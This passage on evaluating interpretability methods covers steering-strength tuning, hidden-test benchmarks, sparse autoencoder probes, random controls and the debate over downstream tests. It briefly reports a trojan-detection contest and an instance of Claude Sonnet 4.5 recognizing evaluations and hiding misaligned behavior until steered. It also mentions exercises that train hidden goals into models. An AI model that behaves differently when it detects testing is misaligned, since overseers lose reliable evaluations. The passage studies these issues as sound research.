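Designers can fix the strength of a steering vector in advance, or fix a rule for choosing it later. AxBench uses a rule. For every method and concept, Wu and colleagues generate answers to 10 instructions at 14 strengths. They choose the strength that scores highest on five of the instructions, then report the score at that strength on the other five.

It matters a great deal to choose the steering strength on different instructions from those used for scoring. If scores vary as much from one prompt to the next as FLAS's do, an average over five prompts has a standard error of about 0.19. Choosing the best of 14 strengths and reporting its score on the same five prompts could inflate that score by as much as 0.3, although the inflation would be smaller in practice because neighboring strengths produce similar answers. For comparison, difference-in-means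 has an average steering score of only 0.24 on AxBench.

The split keeps a lucky choice of strength from inflating the reported score, but each method is still tuned with information about the test concept. The judge rates $14 \times 5 = 70$ answers per concept to choose the strength, and these ratings should count toward the label budget. For most methods, the scale of the strengths also depends on the concept, because it comes from the largest activation in the texts that AxBench uses to evaluate detection. A strict protocol would set the scale from the training texts instead.

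Using a single strength for all concepts, as in FLAS, avoids this drawback and is closer to what a user needs when working with a new concept. But it is a harsh test for a method whose vectors differ in length or effect across concepts. Such a method might have a good direction for every concept and still fail on half of them because the shared strength is too weak or too strong. Both tests are fair if the results table shows which one produced each score. AxBench's prompting and fine-tuning baselines have no strength to tune, so they get neither the benefit nor the drawback of tuning it for each concept.

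### Hidden examples and hidden concepts

Two public evaluations of interpretability methods have used secret test items, but they hid different things.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, or MIB (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), hides examples. Its tasks include arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and working out who received an object in a sentence. In one track, the goal is to find the circuit, meaning the parts of the network that perform the task. In the other, the goal is to find a featurizer, a function that rewrites activations to make a particular variable, such as the carried 1 in an addition, easy to isolate and change.

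For most of the tasks, the organizers keep a private test set that only they can run submissions on. In the task about who received the object, the private sentences use templates, names, places and objects that appear in none of the public sets. This is a good check against memorized wording, but the tasks and variables are public. Participants also upload circuits or featurizers already fitted to each task, so the organizers never run the fitting method on anything new. A high score shows that a circuit or featurizer works on new sentences, but not that the method behind it would find the right one for another task.

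Some of the private sets are also small. The multiple-choice task has 50 private questions, so a single accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. The best of ten equally good and independent submissions would, on average, score almost 9 points above its true accuracy. So far, competition has been limited. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first organized contest on MIB attracted four teams with ten methods, and only one team entered the featurizer track. But the leaderboard remains open, and participants can learn something about the private set from each new round of submissions.

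*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest at a conference on trustworthy machine learning that hid some concepts from contestants. The contest used an image classifier with 16 trojans, planted faults that make the network give a specific wrong answer when a trigger appears in the image. Twelve triggers were public, and contestants competed to produce pictures or captions that would help people recognize them. The other four were secret, and contestants had to identify them knowing that each was an ordinary object.

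The secret triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Two of the five entries identified all four, two identified three, and one identified only the spoon. One of the perfect entries, TextCAVs, looked for concepts that affected the faulty network more than a normal one. It needed only the name of each concept and no example images.

This shows that interpretability tools can help people find a concept they were not told about. But the rules allowed contestants to find the triggers "by any means necessary", so they could change their tools or discard implausible answers as they went. The result is useful, but it measures what a team can do with a tool rather than how a frozen method performs. Four concepts are also too few to rank the entries, since an entry with a 75% chance of finding each trigger would find all four about 32% of the time.

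A test in which a method has to name the concept also needs a rule for which answers to accept. In the contest, Casper and colleagues accepted "wooden spoon" for the spoon and "flowerpot" for the potted plant. These decisions seem reasonable, but the organizers of such a test should write the rule before they see any answers.

Combining the two designs would give a stricter test of generality. Participants would upload the code that fits a featurizer or probe, and the organizers would run it on secret concepts with a fixed number of labels. This would take more work than either evaluation alone, because the organizers would have to run other people's training code and supply labeled examples of every concept.

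### What freezing costs

A frozen method can fail because of one bad default, such as the choice of layer. On the smaller Gemma model, FLAS scored 1.044 at layer 10, 0.946 at layer 15 and 1.015 at layer 20, so a team that had frozen layer 15 would have got a noticeably lower score from essentially the same idea. The choice of layer may matter even more for an SAE probe, because a concept could have a clean latent at one layer and none at another, while an ordinary probe can often combine weaker signals.

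Letting the method choose among several layers reduces this risk, but the choice uses up labels, and with only eight labels it may be little better than a guess. Designers can instead try their defaults on public concepts first, which also catches ordinary bugs. If the frozen method still fails for a trivial reason, they can fix it and report the new score as exploratory, next to the original one. They then need new concepts to test the corrected method properly.

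Much good interpretability research doesn't fit this format because researchers need to be free to change the question after seeing the data. During their sprint, Subhash and Josh looked at the latent that best separated ChatGPT's writing from people's and found that it responded to a period at the end of the text. ChatGPT's texts in that dataset ended with a period more often than people's did, so a probe could do well without learning anything else about the writing. They later found that logistic regression was just as useful in such case studies, but nobody would have thought to list a final period as a test concept.

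Researchers can explore freely on public concepts and save the secret ones for testing claims that a method works in general. The supply of secret concepts then becomes the main constraint. With 1,000 of them, an organizer could run ten tests of 100 concepts each, or two tests of 500, which would better distinguish methods with similar performance.

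## Whether a win can be credited to interpretability

Suppose that an SAE probe passes the strictest version of these tests. With eight labels per concept, it beats every ordinary probe on secret concepts, and nobody has changed its code since the organizers revealed them. Its designers would probably credit interpretability, on the following grounds:

1. Neither kind of probe had more labels than the other or a chance to adapt to the test concepts.
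2. The remaining difference is that the SAE probe works with interpretable latents instead of raw activations.
3. Latents that match concepts people can name should make such concepts easier to learn.
4. So the interpretability of the latents explains the win.

The third step is plausible, at least for faint concepts that have a clean latent. The second step is much weaker, because an SAE probe usually differs from an ordinary probe in several other ways.

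An SAE probe selects its latents and fits its weights without using their descriptions, so its score doesn't depend on whether anyone can understand the latents. Interpretability can help such a probe only indirectly: a latent that responds to one recognizable concept is easy for people to understand, and it may also be a good input for a classifier. When a person or a language model instead chooses latents by reading their descriptions, an evaluator can shuffle the descriptions among the latents and run the method again. If it does just as well, the descriptions weren't helping.

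### A stronger baseline

In 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones. Kantamneni and colleagues wanted to know why their own results were less favorable. One possible reason is that the Anthropic study used a single dataset. Another is that its baseline treated raw activations like SAE latents, taking each coordinate's highest value over all the tokens in a text. Taking the maximum makes little sense for raw activations.

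To test the second explanation, Kantamneni and colleagues ran three comparisons on a random selection of their tasks. When both probes used only the last token, the SAE probe won on 2.2% of the datasets. When the SAE probe could pool over tokens and the baseline still used only the last one, this rose to 19.6%. They then gave the baseline a better way to pool, modeled on the attention mechanism in language models:

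$$\text{score} = \sum_t \alpha_t\,(v \cdot x_t), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{q \cdot x_t}}{\sum_s e^{q \cdot x_s}}$$

Here $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$, $v$ is the usual probe direction, and $q$ is a second learned direction that sets how much each token counts. The SAE probe's win rate fell to 8.7% when both sides of the comparison could use either pooling or the last token, whichever had the better validation score.

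The paper reports 60 datasets, but its percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. If 46 is correct, pooling appeared to give the SAE probe eight extra wins, and a better baseline removed five of them. The numbers are small, but they show how easily a weak baseline can produce an apparent benefit.

A defender of SAEs could reply that critics can always think of another baseline, and that they should work just as hard on improving the SAE probe. Kantamneni and colleagues tried one such change, replacing each latent's value with 1 if it exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise, but it made their SAE probes worse. They ask for equal effort on both sides, which seems a reasonable standard. Evaluators can enforce it by allowing each method the same number of trial settings before they freeze the code.

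The defender has a better reply when labels are scarce. The attention-pooled probe has to learn two directions, or 7,168 numbers for Gemma-2-9B, while taking a maximum requires no learning. Kantamneni and colleagues report one win rate for each setup, so their comparison doesn't show what happens with eight labels. With so few labels, the baseline might be unable to learn which tokens matter, and the SAE probe could keep its lead. That would be an advantage of having coordinates that are individually meaningful. Tillman and Mossing found such a lead for pooled SAE probes on most of their tasks, but they didn't test an attention-pooled baseline.

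### Controls for unlabeled data

The SAE's unlabeled data could also explain the win. If they do, other methods that use the same data should win too, even if their features are harder to interpret. Evaluators can check this with matched controls, each of which keeps some properties of the SAE and removes others:

| Control | What it shares with the SAE | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Principal components | Unlabeled activations | Sparsity and a large dictionary |
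| Dense autoencoder | Unlabeled activations and a similar size | Sparsity |
| Random dictionary | Size and sparsity | Learned directions |
| SAE on a randomly initialized network | Unlabeled text, size, sparsity and training | Anything the network learned |

Principal components are the easiest control to add. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) fits them to 200 million activations and treats each component as a latent. The components reconstruct the activations perfectly, but almost all of them are active on every input. Since they are only a rotation of the activations, logistic regression with an L2 penalty does no better on the full set at its original scale than on the activations themselves. The control is informative only if the probe selects some components or rescales them.

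A dense autoencoder has no sparsity penalty, so if its hidden layer is larger than its input, it can copy the input. It needs some other constraint, such as having to reconstruct clean activations from noisy ones.

In a different test of sparsity's role, Tillman and Mossing max-pooled the SAE encoder's outputs before the step that sets most of them to zero. The resulting probe did as well as one using the sparse latents, so it evidently didn't need sparse inputs. But sparsity may still have contributed to the result, because training for sparsity had determined the encoder's directions.

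#### Random dictionaries

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma-2-2B and compared them with versions whose encoder or decoder directions were frozen at random values. In a softer version, the decoder's directions could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values.

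One of Korznikov and colleagues' tests measures how accurately a classifier can detect a concept from the single best latent, where guessing gives 0.50. In their main comparison, a frozen version scored 0.69 and the ordinary SAE scored 0.72. At another level of sparsity, the ordinary SAE and the frozen-decoder version both scored 0.70, and the frozen-encoder version scored 0.65. They conclude that current tests can't confirm that an SAE has learned meaningful features, and they present this as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs.

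Most of these random dictionaries are still partly trained. When only the decoder is frozen, training still adjusts the encoder, which computes the latents that a probe uses. The softer version also leaves a lot of room for learning. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a similarity of 0.6 to some learned direction, compared with the typical similarity of about 0.02 between two unrelated directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions.

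The frozen encoder is therefore the strictest control for detection. It scores 0.65, three quarters of the way from chance to the ordinary SAE's 0.70. Karvonen and colleagues report the same 0.65 for probes on the best raw coordinates at the same layer of the same model, so training the dictionary seems to add about 0.05 to what arbitrary directions provide. But their benchmark uses 4,000 training examples per task, and the gap might be larger or smaller with eight examples.

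A random dictionary must also be less interpretable than the SAE to be a control for interpretability. Korznikov and colleagues checked this by having one language model describe each latent and another predict from the description which texts would activate it. The predictions were right 88% of the time for the softer version and 90% for the ordinary SAE. If the softer version saved as many labels as the SAE, a defender could credit interpretability for both savings. The frozen-encoder version is a better control in this respect too, because only about 30% of its latents scored above 70%.

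Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four SAE designs accounted for about 71% of the variation but recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. An SAE can account for much of the variation in activations while missing most of the features that produced them, so even a useful SAE may not have recovered the network's own concepts.

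#### Random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the Pythia language models and on copies with random weights. For the largest, 6.9-billion-parameter model, a language model could use the latents' descriptions about equally well whether the network was trained or random. The gap was wider for small models. Scores fell to near chance in another control, where each token received new random numbers every time it appeared.

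A random network can have interpretable latents because its input is already structured. Suppose an input $x$ is a sparse combination $z$ of the items in a dictionary $D$, so that $x = Dz$. If a layer multiplies it by a random matrix $W$, the result is

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The dictionary has changed, but the sparse combination $z$ is the same. Heap and colleagues found signs in small simulations that nonlinear layers can also preserve this structure, and may strengthen it.

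In random networks, latents at every depth tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens, whereas in trained networks, latents in later layers were less tied to particular tokens. A description can therefore be accurate even if the latent does little more than detect a word.

Tests based on labeled concepts seem to be better at separating trained networks from random ones. A later update to *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024), the post that introduced the benchmark, gives results for Pythia-1B. SAEs from the trained network generally scored significantly higher than those from a random one, except on a test of whether removing the latents for one class harms only that class's probe. The researchers advise caution because most of their measures are meant for comparing SAEs on the same network, and ordinary probes also do much worse on a random network.

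An evaluator can allow for this by comparing the SAE probe's lead over an ordinary probe in the two networks. If $a$ is the average score at a given label budget, the quantity of interest is

$$\big(a_{\text{SAE}} - a_{\text{raw}}\big)_{\text{trained}} - \big(a_{\text{SAE}} - a_{\text{raw}}\big)_{\text{random}}$$

A value near zero would suggest that the SAE saves labels by using the structure of text, such as which words appear, rather than anything the network has learned. Text structure could still be enough to detect mentions of bridges.

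If a dense autoencoder saves as many labels as an SAE, the savings should be credited to the unlabeled data. A defender might accept every one of these controls and still say that an SAE's purpose is to save labels by using unlabeled data. Someone who needs a spam filter has no reason to care how it saves labels, but the dense autoencoder would serve that person equally well.

### Supervised learning across many concepts

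HyperSteer and FLAS show that a supervised learner can handle new concepts if it has trained on enough others, so a win on held-out concepts can't by itself be credited to interpretability. For detection, Tillman and Mossing's prompted probes, which did best with few labels, come close to such a system because the language model they use has learned across concepts, although the probes themselves have not.

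Tillman and Mossing combined SAE latents with prompting to detect harassment, and the combinations brought no substantial gain over either method alone. If the latents supplied information that prompting doesn't, the combinations should have done better. They suggest that asking the model a question makes it gather the relevant evidence at the last token, while pooling SAE latents collects much of the same evidence directly from the earlier tokens. The result fits this explanation, but it comes from only one task.

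Another route exists, but that doesn't show that the SAE used it. An SAE trains without concept labels, so its success can't come from supervised practice on thousands of other concepts. It would have a clear advantage if it kept its lead on concepts unlike any in the supervised learner's training set. As test concepts become less like those in the training set, the supervised learner's scores should fall, while the SAE's should depend mainly on whether its dictionary has a suitable latent.

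### Whether classification measures understanding

A more basic doubt is whether a classifier's score is evidence of understanding, since some latents classify well even though their descriptions are wrong or irrelevant. Kantamneni and colleagues found one that detects places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, although its description is "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another, supposedly about mathematical and programming notation, scored about 0.99 on three news-topic tasks, apparently because it was responding to the length of the text.

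The reverse can happen when the labels are wrong. One of the 113 tasks is to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The best latent had an AUROC of only 0.76, but many of its apparent mistakes were sentences such as "He will can go", which the dataset labels as grammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority disagreed with the official label on 25% of them. On those sentences, the single latent agreed with the majority more often than a probe on 128 latents, which agreed considerably more often than logistic regression.

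This is probably because a single latent has no weights to fit to the annotators' mistakes. The ordinary label-based test counted some of the latent's correct judgments as errors. The researchers also found mislabeled sentences by examining logistic regression's most confident disagreements with the labels, so the example isn't a clear win for SAEs. Overall, all the methods were about equally accurate on the majority's labels.

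A measure becomes less reliable once people try to maximize it (Goodhart's law), and this could also happen to label-budget curves. Researchers competing on them may train dictionaries on text that resembles the benchmark's concepts, or give up sparsity wherever it reduces accuracy. Keeping the concepts secret makes it harder to tailor the training text but doesn't stop researchers from giving up sparsity, so the curve could improve while the latents become harder to understand.

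#### The case for downstream tests

Google DeepMind's interpretability team defends tests on practical tasks in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post. The team calls these proxy tasks because they stand in for the real goal of making future AI systems safe. It spent much of 2024 on SAEs and judged them mainly by how accurately they reconstructed activations with few latents. The team now thinks this taught it little about whether SAEs were useful. It learned more by testing specific predictions, such as that sparse SAE probes would handle unfamiliar inputs better, which turned out to be largely wrong.

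The team still regards SAEs as a powerful tool for finding things nobody was looking for, but recommends building a dataset when the concept is already known. One of its main examples is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behavior on existing tests, partly because it recognized that they were tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for that recognition, its rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better at this than ordinary steering, despite years of work on finding cleaner directions.

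Kantamneni and colleagues similarly argue that if SAEs really help people understand networks, they should improve performance on a task that is hard to fake.

The DeepMind team acknowledges the danger of Goodhart's law. Its example is a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", so it does well on a benchmark but misses real deception. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly supports the team's approach, treats this as the main risk.

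#### The case against relying on them

Jack Lindsey, who leads a team at Anthropic, puts less weight on such tasks. According to the DeepMind post, he finds them useful for checking a result at the end but not very helpful during the research. His team prefers to explore an interesting question with whatever tools are available until it understands what is going on. A reader commenting on the post goes further and argues that nobody can plan the most important breakthroughs around their eventual use, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world.

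*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, an essay responding to the DeepMind post, objects to using interpretability tools while judging them only by a downstream score. It advises researchers to "either commit to understanding the machine or commit to moving the metric". The author describes pure interpretability research as a slow bet whose benefits nobody can specify in advance, and admits that this is hard to argue for when safety seems urgent.

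Karvonen and colleagues, who build benchmarks, share some of these concerns. They warn that their scores may not reflect what researchers learn by examining latents by hand, and that tests with known concepts cover only a small fraction of a dictionary.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a practical test doesn't have to involve classification. The DeepMind team recommends exercises in which some researchers train a hidden goal into a model and others try to discover it. This tests understanding more directly than a spam probe does, and evaluators could still limit the labels or time available. The critics have a good case that an SAE's loss on a label-budget curve is weak evidence about its value for discovery. But their argument implies that a win is also weak evidence of understanding, so it can't be used to credit the win to interpretability.

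### Crossing budgets, concepts and controls

To find out what a win means, evaluators can vary the possible causes together in a factorial design, an experiment that tests every combination of several factors. Three factors are enough here:

- **Label budget:** for example, 8, 32, 128 and 512 labels per concept.
- **Concepts:** one list that designers may use for development and for training supervised learners, and another that stays secret. The evaluator groups similar concepts and assigns each group to a list at random.
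- **Features:** raw activations, SAE latents, each of the matched controls, and the raw activations of the random network.

Every set of features gets the same labeled examples, access to tokens and amount of tuning. With seven sets of features, four budgets, 100 concepts in each of two lists and ten draws of labeled examples, the design requires 56,000 probes. Most would take little time to train compared with an SAE. The comparison can also include a supervised learner trained on the development concepts, as an eighth method.

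Here are some invented results for the secret concepts, as average AUROCs:

| Features | 8 labels | 512 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| SAE latents | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Dense autoencoder | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Random dictionary | 0.77 | 0.91 |

The SAE leads the raw activations by 0.06 with 8 labels and trails them by 0.01 with 512, so it saves labels when they are scarce. But the dense autoencoder has nearly the same advantage, so sparsity or interpretability can account for only 0.01 of the SAE's lead.

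Even that 0.01 might be chance. If the difference between the two methods has a standard deviation of 0.10 across concepts, the mean difference over 100 concepts has a standard error of 0.01. The difference in the SAE's lead between the two lists, which share no concepts, would have a standard error of about 0.014.

The same experiment can support three different claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

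| Claim | Outcome that would support it | Outcome that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| "Saves labels" | The SAE leads a strong raw-activation baseline at small budgets, and the lead shrinks as labels increase | No lead at small budgets, or a lead that vanishes when the baseline can use the same tokens |
| "Generalizes across concepts" | With the method frozen, the lead is about as large on secret concepts as on development ones, including secret concepts unlike any in development | A lead only on development concepts or close relatives of them |
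| "Works because the features are interpretable" | The SAE beats every matched control, and more interpretable SAEs save more labels | A control with less interpretable features saves as many labels |

If the lead stays just as large with plentiful labels, the baseline is probably too weak.

Crediting a win to interpretability requires more than beating the controls, because an SAE differs from each control in other ways too. Researchers could train several SAEs on the same data at different sparsity levels, measure how well people can predict the latents' behavior on new texts, and see whether the most predictable SAEs also save the most labels. The evidence so far isn't encouraging, since Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs with fewer active latents are often easier to interpret, while Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAEs with more active latents make better probes. But the probe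 comparison used up to 1,024 labels per task, and the SAEs could rank differently with eight labels.
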